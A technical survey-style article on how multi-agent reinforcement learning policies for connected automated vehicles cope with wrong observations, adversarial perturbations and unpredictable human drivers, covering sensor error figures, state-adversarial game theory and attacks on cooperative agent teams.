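# Robustness of multi-agent driving policies to wrong observations and unpredictable human drivers

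## How coordinated vehicles decide, and what can be wrong with what they observe

A connected automated vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges messages with other vehicles. Nearby CAVs can coordinate, for instance when one slows down to let another merge. Researchers often train them to do this with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to increase their total reward. After training, each vehicle chooses its own actions based on what it observes at that moment, without a central controller.

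A coordinated vehicle can fail because its observation is wrong or because people are driving some of the cars nearby. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) sends no messages and does not coordinate with other vehicles. Traffic that includes both coordinated and human-driven vehicles is called mixed traffic.

### A merge with four cars

In this example, a ramp joins a single through lane. Car A, a CAV, is on the ramp. Two more CAVs, B and C, are on the through lane with B in front, and a human drives car D between them. A has to merge before the ramp ends.

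Car A measures its own speed, acceleration and lane. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detect nearby cars, including D. B and C broadcast their positions and speeds, so A can track them even when a truck blocks its view. A gets information about D only from its own sensors or from what B and C detect and pass on. Some designs add a third source, such as the roadside unit in *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025), which sends each automated car the average speed and density of traffic before the merge, within it and on the ramp.

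A then chooses an action. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) lets each car go left, go right, cruise, speed up or slow down. Lower-level controllers turn that choice into steering and throttle. The cars in *Z-Merge* can also set an exact acceleration, between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², or request a gap of 5 to 20 m. When the merge works, C slows down, a gap opens behind D, and A moves into it. If A believes that D is ten metres further ahead than it is, A moves into D's side.

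### The vocabulary

The *state* is the true positions and speeds of all four cars. The *observation* is the information one agent receives about the state. In Chen and colleagues' work, it is a table with a row for each of the five nearest vehicles within 150 m. Each row holds a flag for whether the vehicle is present, its position relative to the observer (lengthwise and sideways), and its relative speed in the same two directions.

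A *decentralised policy* is a rule by which each agent picks its own action from its own observation, $a_i = \pi(o_i)$. Training tunes that rule to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Designers choose the reward to reflect what they want the cars to do. Chen and colleagues penalise collisions most heavily, and add terms for speed, following distance and time spent waiting on the ramp. They also average each car's reward with those of its neighbours, which gives C a reason to make room for A.

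A *critic* is a network that estimates the expected return from a situation. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action did better or worse than usual. A *shared policy* is one network copied into every car. The copies act differently because they receive different observations. Sharing lets every car's experience improve the same network and lets the number of cars change without retraining, but it also means that any weakness in the network is present in every car.

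### Training with more than the car will know

Learning as a team is harder than learning alone, because from A's point of view the world keeps changing as B and C learn. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) analyzed a simple case in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 and score only if they all choose the same number. If the agents start by choosing at random, the chance that an update from a single try points in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so each extra agent halves it.

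Their remedy was to give the critic full information during training, including every agent's actions. Once those actions are known, the next state no longer depends on how the agents' policies have changed, so the learning problem stays stationary. The policies receive only local observations, and after training they run without the critic. This is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative MARL.

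Two algorithms of this kind recur in work on driving.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes. MAPPO, its multi-agent version, gives the critic information about the whole scene while each policy still acts on its own observation.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains policies that each output one definite action, such as an acceleration. It gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observation and action as input. Training then shifts each policy's output in the direction that raises its critic's estimate.

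The critic can have this privileged view because it is used only in training, as Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. This is a drawback for robustness, because the only component that saw the true state is not deployed in the car. On the road, the policy has only its observation and cannot tell whether it is accurate unless somebody builds in a check.

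### How wrong observations get

Errors in a car's estimated position can be judged against published accuracy requirements, which *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects. Cooperative manoeuvres such as a merge require accuracy of about 0.15 m, and an automated mid-size car on a freeway requires 0.24 m sideways. For the freeway case, the positioning system must also warn the car when the error exceeds an alert limit of 0.72 m, with a permitted failure rate of one per hundred million hours.

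**Localisation.** Satellite positioning alone is far less accurate than this. *Location as a service with a MEC architecture* (2026) reports that its errors often exceed 5 m, because satellite clocks and orbits drift, the atmosphere delays the signals, and buildings reflect them. Corrections from ground stations can reduce the error to decimetres or even centimetres under a clear sky, but may not do so among tall buildings. In a stationary urban test, *UrbanV2X* (2025) reports a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.0 m with an ordinary correction station and 8.4 m with one at the roadside. A motorway ramp usually has more open sky, and cars also match camera and lidar data against maps, so 15 m is at the high end of the range of likely errors.

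Heading errors also matter when cars pool what they see. If B misjudges its heading by one degree, a car it reports 100 m ahead will appear 1.7 m to the side of its true position, which is about half a lane. Methods designed to handle such errors can compensate for much of them. The method in *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) scored 65.7 out of 100 on detection with noise of up to 1 m in position and 1° in heading, compared with 61.4 for an earlier method.

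**Sensor noise, missed cars and phantoms.** Onboard sensors misplace cars, overlook them, and report cars that are not there. Benchmarks combine all three errors into one score between 0 and 1, average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if the reported box overlaps the true one by enough. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three instrumented cars through intersections, highway ramps and car parks. A single car with lidar and camera scored 0.72 when a 30% overlap was enough and 0.23 when 70% was required. The sensors and scenes were the same, so most of that drop comes from cars that were detected but placed slightly wrong or given the wrong size. With data from two more cars, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.35.

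**Late and lost messages.** Sending one message every 100 ms fits both the European and the American standards, according to *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026). A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. *Know What, Know Why* (2025) gives a reception rate above 95% within 50 m. At a 5% loss rate, three losses in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries if losses were independent. They probably are not, since Wu and colleagues measured loss and delay that rose and fell as cars moved and competed for the channel. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) uses the term "wireless blind spot" for the stretch in which a car gets nothing new from a neighbour.

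The position error caused by a blind spot depends on how the receiver estimates the neighbour's position in the meantime. If the blind spot lasts half a second and the neighbour is travelling at 30 m/s, a receiver that keeps the last reported position is off by 15 m at the end. A receiver that assumes constant speed is off only if the neighbour's motion changes, and braking at 4.5 m/s² would produce an error of a bit over half a metre.

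Sharing raw or lightly processed sensor data is harder because there is much more of it. Wu and colleagues tested several methods over real vehicle radios. The one that sent the most data would have needed 107 seconds to deliver a single frame from three partners, and its detection score (at the lenient 30% overlap threshold) fell from 0.81 on an ideal link to 0.32. The one that sent the least needed 0.9 seconds, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.75. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) shows that message delay and position error can also cause collisions.

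**False messages and spoofing.** *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) lists malicious messages among the serious threats to shared perception, because one that enters the shared data can compromise a vehicle's safety. Satellite spoofing makes a receiver report a false position, so even a non-malicious vehicle can have its own location wrong and pass the error on in each message it sends. In both cases the attacker chooses the size of the error, limited in practice by what the receiving vehicle will accept as plausible.

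### Noise, bias and the worst case

A *perturbation* is the difference between the true observation and the one the agent receives, whatever its cause. Its pattern over time matters as much as its size, and three patterns need separate names.

*Random noise* changes from reading to reading. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) tested CAVs among HDVs with errors drawn uniformly between −3 and 3 (the paper gives no unit). If the errors are in metres, one reading is typically off by 1.7 m, but the average of ten readings of an unchanging gap is off by only about 0.55 m, so a policy with some memory can reduce the error by combining readings.

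*Persistent bias* does not average out. If every reading of a gap is 4.5 m too long, ten readings are no better than one. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also applied errors of about 4 to 5 that kept their sign, either to all cars for a stretch of time or to a few chosen cars for a whole run. A badly placed correction station or a spoofed receiver produces such errors.

A *worst-case perturbation* is the one an *adversary*, an imagined or trained opponent, picks to do the most harm at that moment. It might shift D forward in A's view at one moment and back at the next. "Most harm" here means the lowest return, which need not mean the most crashes. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a standard MADDPG policy with random faults in a merge of four automated cars, then tested it against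 a trained adversary. The average reward fell from −1.26 to −4.91, but the collision rate also fell, from 21.2% to 18.4%. Their explanation is that an adversary can also lower the reward by making cars brake unnecessarily, which wastes time and may make the road safer.

An adversary without limits would make every policy look hopeless, so researchers set a *perturbation budget*, written ε. It is a bound on each measured quantity: for every entry k in the observation,

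$$|\tilde{o}_k - o_k| \le \varepsilon_k$$

where õ is what the agent receives and o is the truth. With a budget of 3 m, a true gap of 20 m may appear as anything from 17 to 23 m. Shi and colleagues justify the bound on the ground that huge errors are easy to detect anyway. They apply the same number to distance and to speed, which is convenient but a little odd. Being 3 m wrong about a 40 m gap is tolerable, whereas being 3 m/s wrong about relative speed can hide the fact that the gap is closing.

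Budgets also exclude some kinds of error. Shi and colleagues perturb only the relative position and speed of other cars, and leave the flag for whether a car is present unchanged. Their model therefore can't represent a missed car or a phantom one, however large the perturbation. Both they and Zhang and colleagues also assume that each car knows its own state exactly, which is false when there is a localisation error or a spoofed receiver. Shi and colleagues do allow large errors, though. Their adversary shifted positions by 9.10 m on average and speeds by 3.46 m/s, which is closer to uncorrected satellite positioning in a city than to a working lidar.

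### Not knowing where, and not knowing what next

Even if every observation is perfect, including those of D's position and speed, A still cannot determine whether D will let it in.

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated car cannot read other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres, and has to infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. In the notation above, ignorance about where D is means that õ differs from o. Ignorance about what D will do concerns the next state, so it remains even when õ and o are identical. Better sensors, more messages and tighter budgets reduce the first kind of ignorance but do little for the second, since D may not have decided yet when A has to make its own decision.

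Simulation tends to hide this second kind. Chen and colleagues simulate human drivers with a *driver model*, in this case two standard formulas, one for acceleration and one for lane changes. A policy trained with only one driver model learns to predict its formulas, which real drivers may not follow.

The two kinds need different remedies, but in traffic one can lead to the other. A has to guess D's intention from D's movement, so an error of 3 m/s in D's speed can make a yielding driver look like one racing for the gap. Wrong observations can also make automated cars unpredictable. With a shared policy, A could in principle predict what C will do by running its own copy of the network on C's observation. If C's observation is wrong and A cannot detect the error, that prediction fails, and C becomes about as hard to predict as D.

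## What the best response to perturbed observations can and cannot be

A budget limits how wrong an observation can be, but it does not determine how a vehicle should act when any observation may be wrong by that much. Theorists model this problem as a game in which one player chooses the vehicle's actions and the other chooses its observations, and they ask whether some policy is the best response to the worst observations.

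### One agent, one adversary

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the single-agent version, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary that knows the true state s and shows the agent some state from an allowed set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s and that action. For a car with a satellite receiver, B(s) might contain every position within 3 m of the real one.

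If the policy π is fixed, the damage can be calculated. The worst-case return V from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

and applying the right-hand side over and over, from any starting guess, converges to the answer.

Finding the best policy is harder, because there may not be one. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a three-state example with perturbed observations in which no policy, deterministic or random, is best from every state. In the same example, every deterministic policy does worse than a certain random policy from at least one state.

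Adversarial perturbation of observations differs from ordinary partial observability because the adversary's choice depends on the policy. If the policy changes, the most harmful observation changes too. The usual model of partial observability, the partially observable Markov decision process, has a fixed observation rule. For example, a sensor might place a car 3 m too far ahead one time in ten whatever the policy is, so a policy can adapt to the error.

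### A team in which every agent has its own adversary

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the model to teams and called the result a *state-adversarial Markov game*. In true state s, adversary i shows agent i a state from an allowed set that always includes s. Each agent then acts on the state it was shown. The true state and the agents' joint action determine the next state and the team's shared reward. The agents try to raise the return, and the adversaries try to lower it.

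The team version adds the possibility that two agents receive contradictory observations of the same road at the same moment, with neither knowing what the other was shown. If the adversaries' rules are fixed, the game reduces to a decentralised partially observable process, the standard model of a team with partial views. The model simplifies driving by assuming that an agent whose adversary does nothing sees the complete state, whereas a real car's sensors have limited range and can be blocked by trucks.

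### A game with two agents and two states

Han and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game small enough to solve by hand. Two agents each choose between two actions. They earn 1 for choosing the same action in the *match state* or different actions in the *differ state*, and 0 otherwise. The team switches states whenever the actions match and otherwise stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Each agent has an adversary that can show it either state at any step.

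Without adversaries, the team can earn 100 from either state by matching in the match state, which moves it to the differ state, and then differing forever. For example, agent 1 can always play the same action, while agent 2 copies it in the match state and plays the other action in the differ state. If adversaries reverse every observation, the agents differ in the match state, earn nothing and stay there. In the differ state they match, earn nothing and move to the match state, where they are stuck. The policy that is best without adversaries therefore earns 0 from either state when they are present.

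Three other policies ignore the observations, so the adversaries cannot affect them. The table gives each policy's worst-case return, first from each state and then averaged under two probability distributions over the starting state.

| Policy | From match state | From differ state | Equal odds | 80% differ state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match or differ as observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
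| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 | 50 | 49.85 |

A team that always matches alternates between the states and earns a reward every second step. It does slightly better when it starts in the match state because it gets the first reward immediately.

No policy is best from both states. Always differing earns 100 from the differ state, so a policy that is best from both must also earn 100 there. To do so, the agents must differ whatever they observe, because the adversaries can show them anything. But the adversaries can show them the same observations in the match state, so the agents would differ there too and earn 0, while always matching earns 50.25.

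The trade-off can be written out in full. Suppose the agents ignore their observations and match with probability x at every step. Their returns from the match state, V₁, and from the differ state, V₂, satisfy

$$V_1 = x(1+\gamma V_2) + (1-x)\gamma V_1, \qquad V_2 = (1-x)(1+\gamma V_2) + x\gamma V_1$$

Adding the two equations gives V₁ + V₂ = 1/(1 − γ) = 100 for every x, so the team loses from one starting state whatever it gains from the other.

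The game also shows a drawback of shared policies. To always differ, one agent must play the first action and the other the second. Two copies of one network that receive the same observation can't reliably do this unless each also receives an input identifying which agent it is. Without that input, the best they can do is randomise, and then they match at least half the time. Identical copies can therefore guarantee no more than 50 from the differ state, where two specialised agents can guarantee 100.

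### What always exists, and what the starting odds decide

Han and colleagues prove that a best adversary exists for any fixed team policy. Because the adversaries know the true state, they face an ordinary Markov decision process with the rewards negated, which always has a solution that is best from every state. The agents are not guaranteed such a solution, as the two-state game shows.

Their alternative is to stop asking for the best result from every state. A *robust agent policy* maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states:

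$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{s} \mu(s) \, W_\pi(s)$$

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and W(s) is the return that policy π earns from there against the most harmful adversaries. With finitely many states and actions, a policy that achieves this maximum always exists. The proof is short in outline: the average varies continuously with the policy, the set of policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum.

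The best policy then depends on the starting odds. At equal odds, the three policies that ignore observations tie at 50. If the team starts in the differ state 80% of the time, always differing is best, with 80. If it starts there less than half the time, always matching is best by a small margin.

That makes the starting distribution an important design choice. The policy that scores 80 has a higher average than coin tossing, but it scores nothing in the 20% of runs that start in the match state, whereas coin tossing guarantees 50 in every run. For a merge, μ would be the mix of traffic situations in the training simulator, so a policy could be "robust" in this sense and still fail completely in a situation that the simulator rarely produces.

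### Equilibrium, and two papers that seem to disagree

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. This is a weaker condition than being the best joint policy, since two agents may be stuck at a poor result that neither can improve without the other. Han and colleagues say that an equilibrium that holds from every state is not guaranteed to exist when adversaries control the observations.

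Their proof uses a variant of the two-state game in which matching in the match state keeps the team there. The team then does best by always matching if it starts in one state and always differing if it starts in the other, and no policy does both. But an equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and tossing coins meets that requirement. If one agent tosses a coin, the other will match it half the time whatever it does, and the adversaries gain nothing by perturbing observations. So the variant does have an equilibrium, with a value of 50 from either starting state.

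The theorem still holds, because a single agent counts as a team of one. With one agent, an equilibrium from every state must include a policy whose worst-case return is the best possible from every state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already shown that such a policy may not exist.

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, prove that an equilibrium does exist in almost the same model. All six of its authors also worked on the other paper, so the disagreement is presumably not an oversight. The proof assumes that

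- rewards are bounded,
- states and actions are finite in number,
- the rules for rewards and transitions stay the same over time,
- all agents share one reward,
- in each true state, the adversary's choices correspond one-to-one with observations.

When Han and colleagues compare the results, they point to the last condition, which they read as saying that the adversaries map true states to observations one-to-one. If that mapping is also fixed, each observation stands for exactly one true state, so the perturbation only renames the states. They prove that the game is then an ordinary Markov game, which is known to have an equilibrium. On this reading the two papers agree. The problem arises when two true states that need different actions can look the same, which a fixed one-to-one mapping rules out.

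The condition as He and colleagues write it is weaker, though, and only requires that different choices by the adversary produce different observations within one true state. The adversaries in the two-state game meet that requirement, since they can leave the observation alone or switch it, but they can still make both states look alike. If one agent controls both actions in that game, all five assumptions hold, yet no policy is best from both states, so no equilibrium holds from both. The existence theorem seems to need the stronger reading of the condition.

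He and colleagues tested their approach on a variant of the game in which the state changes only after the team earns a reward. The equilibrium is again coin tossing, which earns 50, compared with the 100 the team could earn without adversaries. Their learning algorithm converged to 49.99. The rule change greatly affects the other policies; always matching, for instance, now earns at most one reward, after which the team is stuck in the differ state.

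The RMAAC paper prefers an equilibrium to a worst-case maximum because an equilibrium can also describe agents with different rewards. That would suit cars with different owners, but the existence proof covers only agents that share a reward. Each paper also builds a training algorithm for its chosen goal, RMA3C for the robust agent policy and RMAAC for the equilibrium.

### What memory changes

All the policies so far act only on the latest observation, but even a little memory can help. In the two-state game, agents that can count steps could match once and differ from then on, still ignoring their observations. This earns the full 100 from the match state, compared with 50.25 for the best policy without memory, but 0 from the differ state. If the team starts in the match state 80% of the time, the average is 80, and the adversaries cannot lower it.

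Memory still doesn't produce a policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from both states, the agents would have to match on the first step in one and differ in the other, but the adversaries can make the first observation identical. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) show that, for a single agent, even a policy that uses the whole history can't be best from every start in the 2020 example. Once the starting distribution is given, however, an equilibrium exists, and the agent's policy in it is the one with the best worst-case return. Their proof needs an agent that remembers everything it has observed and done, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a team of cars that each remember only their own observations.

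Adversaries can use memory too, so giving both sides memory does not always help the agent. In a two-step game that the paper solves exactly, the agent's value is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both have memory. In the Atari game Freeway, which is about crossing a busy road, memory on both sides helped the agent. Kaplowitz and colleagues chose two opening screens similar enough for the adversary to make them look alike, and started the agent in either with equal probability. The value was 0.857 with no adversary, 0.759 with both sides memoryless, and 0.817 with memory on both sides. The history helped the agent detect manipulation and recover more than half of the value it had lost to the adversary in the memoryless case.

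These solutions are slow to compute. On randomly generated games, looking two steps further ahead made solving take 20 to 30 times as long. Freeway ran for only twelve decisions, each lasting 30 frames. A merge takes longer and involves several agents, so these exact solutions are more useful for checking ideas than for driving.

### Uncertainty about what happens next

Much of the recent theory with "robust" in its title addresses uncertain transitions rather than perturbed observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two problems. In a *robust Markov decision process* and its multi-agent version, a robust Markov game, the agents see the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain. In driving, the observation set covers errors about where car D is, while the transition set covers errors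 about what D will do next.

The second problem is easier in one respect, because equilibria exist under fairly general conditions. As Han and colleagues explain, agents that see the true state can solve each state separately and combine the answers into one policy. Observation errors prevent this because the agent doesn't know which state's answer to use. The state-by-state reasoning still applies when the adversary takes actions, such as pushing a robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) relies on the fact that this kind of game always has an equilibrium if states and actions are finite. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) extends the existence result to agents that care about their long-run reward per step, without discounting. This objective arguably suits continuous motorway traffic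 better than a single merge.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members share a reward and act separately. It uses two kinds of uncertainty set, each of size ρ and built around a nominal model. For example, the nominal model might give an 80% chance that D yields, with ρ set to 0.1.

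- A *contamination* set assumes that the nominal model holds with weight 90% and that anything at all may happen with the other 10%. The chance that D yields then lies between 72% and 82%.
- A *total variation* set lets up to 10 percentage points of probability move from some outcomes to others, so the chance lies between 70% and 90%.

Qu and colleagues also show that a team can go wrong if each agent prepares for its own worst case. Car A might plan for car D to speed up while car C plans for it to brake, and their cautious actions may conflict. In their solution, all agents prepare for the single case that is worst for the team. The value calculated this way is a guaranteed minimum as long as the real environment lies inside the set. The guarantee does not apply if real drivers yield only 50% of the time, because that rate is outside the set.

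Their model also assumes that the agents' observations together determine the true state, which rules out the errors that Han and colleagues study. A car in mixed traffic faces both kinds of error, but none of these theorems covers both at once.

### Are worst-case goals too pessimistic?

A policy that prepares for the worst case can earn less when the worst case doesn't happen. In the two-state game, suppose nobody is attacking and agent 2's observation is wrong at random with probability p at each step. Agent 1 ignores its observations, so the ordinary policy earns a reward whenever agent 2 sees the right state, and its return is 100(1 − p). With 5% of observations wrong, it earns 95, while the cautious policy, which tosses a coin, earns 50. The cautious policy is better only if more than half of the observations are wrong. The robustness tests by He and colleagues were in that range, because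 their "strong" adversaries changed an observation more often than they left it alone.

One reply is that the game gives the adversaries far too much power, since they can pass off any state as any other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial without limits on the adversary, and they restrict B(s) to states near the true one. With a 3 m error in D's position, a 60 m gap still looks large, so caution worsens performance only when a few metres change the right action. This is a good reply, but it is hard to choose a budget large enough for the guarantee to cover real faults without making the car wait on the ramp.

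Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss. The gap between a policy's normal return and its worst-case return is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R| \; \times \; \max_{s,\,\tilde{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)$$

The last factor, the total variation distance, measures how much a perturbation can change the policy's action probabilities. The theorem supports training policies that react smoothly to small changes in what they observe, but it is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance is multiplied by about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a perturbation shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

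The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies for this kind of smoothness in ten environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, and in several of them the robust policies scored higher even with no adversary present. So the loss in performance seen in the two-state game isn't inevitable. It is largest where nearby observations call for opposite actions, as they always do in that game.

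A worst-case goal also doesn't require knowing how likely each error is. This advantage matters most for spoofing and persistent bias. The probabilities of ordinary sensor noise can be measured, so the case for ignoring them is much weaker.

Another way to reduce the pessimism is to make the adversary more realistic. Kaplowitz and colleagues cite work that limits attacks to those that are hard to detect, and other work in which successive perturbations depend on each other. Limits like these would stop an adversary from moving D forward ten metres at one moment and back ten metres at the next, which it can do when the budget applies to each observation separately.

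## How one wrong observation spreads through a team

The adversaries in the theory above can change every agent's observation at every step. Real faults often start smaller, with one car briefly misjudging one distance. The harm depends largely on how the other cars respond.

### From a misread gap to a failed merge

In the four-car merge, suppose C learned in training to slow down as A draws level on the ramp, which opens a gap behind the human-driven car D. Suppose also that C's lidar places A ten metres behind its actual position.

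1. C's observation no longer resembles the ones in which it learned to slow down, so C keeps its speed. The same error might have changed nothing a few seconds earlier. An observation error does harm only if it pushes the agent from one action to another.
2. A observes everything correctly, but it is now next to a C that has not slowed. In training, C had nearly always slowed by this point.
3. Training adjusted A's network only on the situations that came up, so its output here is an extrapolation. A might speed up to get ahead of C, or it might brake.
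4. Say A brakes. C's lidar recovers, and C correctly observes an almost stationary car near the end of the ramp. That was rare in training too, so C's next action is also an extrapolation. D's driver, meanwhile, reacts to both of them.

By the third step, A is behaving strangely, but a check of its sensors would find no fault because the error was C's. That error may have lasted half a second.

That makes the origin of a failure hard to identify afterwards. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compare the problem to a row of dominoes in which the first falls slowly and a later one falls dramatically. Their method first looks for agents whose policies have become unusually sensitive to small changes in observation, and flags the earliest. It then works backwards, using the critic to determine which other agent's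 actions most affected the flagged agent's expected return and whether small deviations had a growing effect. If it finds a stronger source upstream, the search repeats from that agent.

Shefin and colleagues tested this on 100 episodes of the strategy game StarCraft II and 500 episodes of Simple Spread, in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The method found the true source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. It assumes that each failure has a single starting point, so it doesn't cover a bad broadcast that misleads several cars at once. It also needs a critic, so it is better suited to investigating a recorded failure than to stopping one on the road.

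### Why copies of one network fail together

Cars that run copies of the same policy switch from one action to another at exactly the same observations, while separately trained policies would probably switch at different ones. If car A broadcasts a false position to cars B and C, and B and C are in similar situations, they make the same mistake at the same moment.

Suppose each of two cars takes a wrong action in 2% of steps. Both are wrong in 0.04% of steps if their mistakes are independent, and in 2% of steps, fifty times as often, if their mistakes always coincide. Real teams fall between these two cases because each copy of the policy observes the road from a different place.

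Over a whole run, even rare mistakes become almost certain. With four agents, 64 steps and a 2% chance of a wrong action per agent and step, the chance of at least one wrong action is

$$1 - 0.98^{4 \times 64} \approx 99.4\%$$

if mistakes are independent. The average is about five wrong actions per run. If all four agents always made their mistakes together, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Correlation therefore makes a perfect run more likely, but when something does go wrong, no car is left to compensate.

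Avoiding every error is hard at these odds. Halving the error rate to 1% still leaves a 92% chance of at least one wrong action, and getting that chance below 10% requires an error rate of about 0.04%, nearly fifty times lower than the original. Recovering from errors can achieve a similar result. If the error rate stays at 2% but the team recovers from 99 of every 100 wrong actions, only about 5% of runs contain an unrecovered error. This calculation optimistically treats recoveries as independent, but a team already in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to make another mistake.

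### One misled agent in StarCraft

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this kind of fragility. Lin and colleagues trained a team of five StarCraft units with QMIX, an algorithm that estimates the value of each agent's possible actions and, during training only, uses a second network to combine these estimates into a value for the team. They then perturbed only one unit's observations.

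Their attack had two steps. A separate policy learned which actions by that unit would cost the team most. A search then looked for changes to the 96 numbers in the unit's observation that would make its network choose those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero. (The paper's results table gives the starting win rate as 99.8%.)

The misled unit typically walked away from its team at the start and hid until the others were almost beaten. It then approached the enemy, backed off and died. The other four units had accurate observations throughout, but the team lost every game.

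The attack explains only part of the team's losses, though. When Lin and colleagues made the same unit act at random, the team won 3.4% of its games. Most of the drop in wins therefore came from losing a dependable fifth member, which a random software fault could also cause. The perturbations were also fairly large. On average, the absolute changes added up to 8.3 on features scaled from −1 to 1, and the attack altered selected features instead of spreading a small change over all of them.

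Team performance collapsed similarly in later tests. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), QMIX and MAPPO teams that had won every game fell to win rates below 15%. A team of grid robots, covered in the next section, went from 95.8% success to 2.5%. In the 2022 tests, the MAPPO team held up somewhat better than the QMIX team, although the networks that choose actions have the same structure in both. The paper's hypothesis is that the difference comes from the network that evaluates the team during training.

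Attackers don't always need detailed knowledge of the policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attackers who could alter observations, and in some cases read them, but had no access to the policy, its actions or its rewards. These attackers tried only to make the agents' views of the scene disagree. Across 22 tasks, this was often as harmful as an attack based on an imitation of the policy, though in several StarCraft games the attackers who could not read observations did little better than random noise.

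Performance fell fastest on tasks that required close cooperation, such as a foraging game in which agents can collect food only if they all act at once. Many of the affected teams still finished, but more slowly. Foraging episodes became up to 285% longer at the largest perturbation budget. At the smallest budget, the change ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer. Such delays would matter in a merge because the ramp ends.

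This kind of disagreement can arise without an attacker. If satellite positioning errors place B 2 m too far forward and C 2 m too far back, each error may be tolerable for a car driving alone, but the two cars' estimates of the space between them differ by 4 m.

### Robustness and recovery in 82,620 experiments

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these questions, distinguishes *robustness* from *resilience*, or recovery. Robustness is the return a team earns during a disturbance, and resilience is the return it earns afterward, starting from whatever state the disturbance left behind.

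A team that can recover from unusual formations may still not tolerate sensor noise, and vice versa. For example, a drone swarm might reassemble from any scattered formation but fail under constant sensor noise, because the noise keeps disrupting its fine control. Another swarm might fly steadily through the noise but fail to recover from an unusual formation, because its training rarely started from one.

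Li and colleagues used 18 tasks in four environments:

- two robot hands manipulating objects (six tasks),
- swarms of quadrotor drones (six),
- traffic, including signal timing and cars keeping their distance in a line (three),
- voltage control in a power grid (three).

They call these real-world environments because the robot simulators allow transfer to hardware and the other two use real data, but all the experiments ran in simulation. The algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO and trains a separate policy for each agent.

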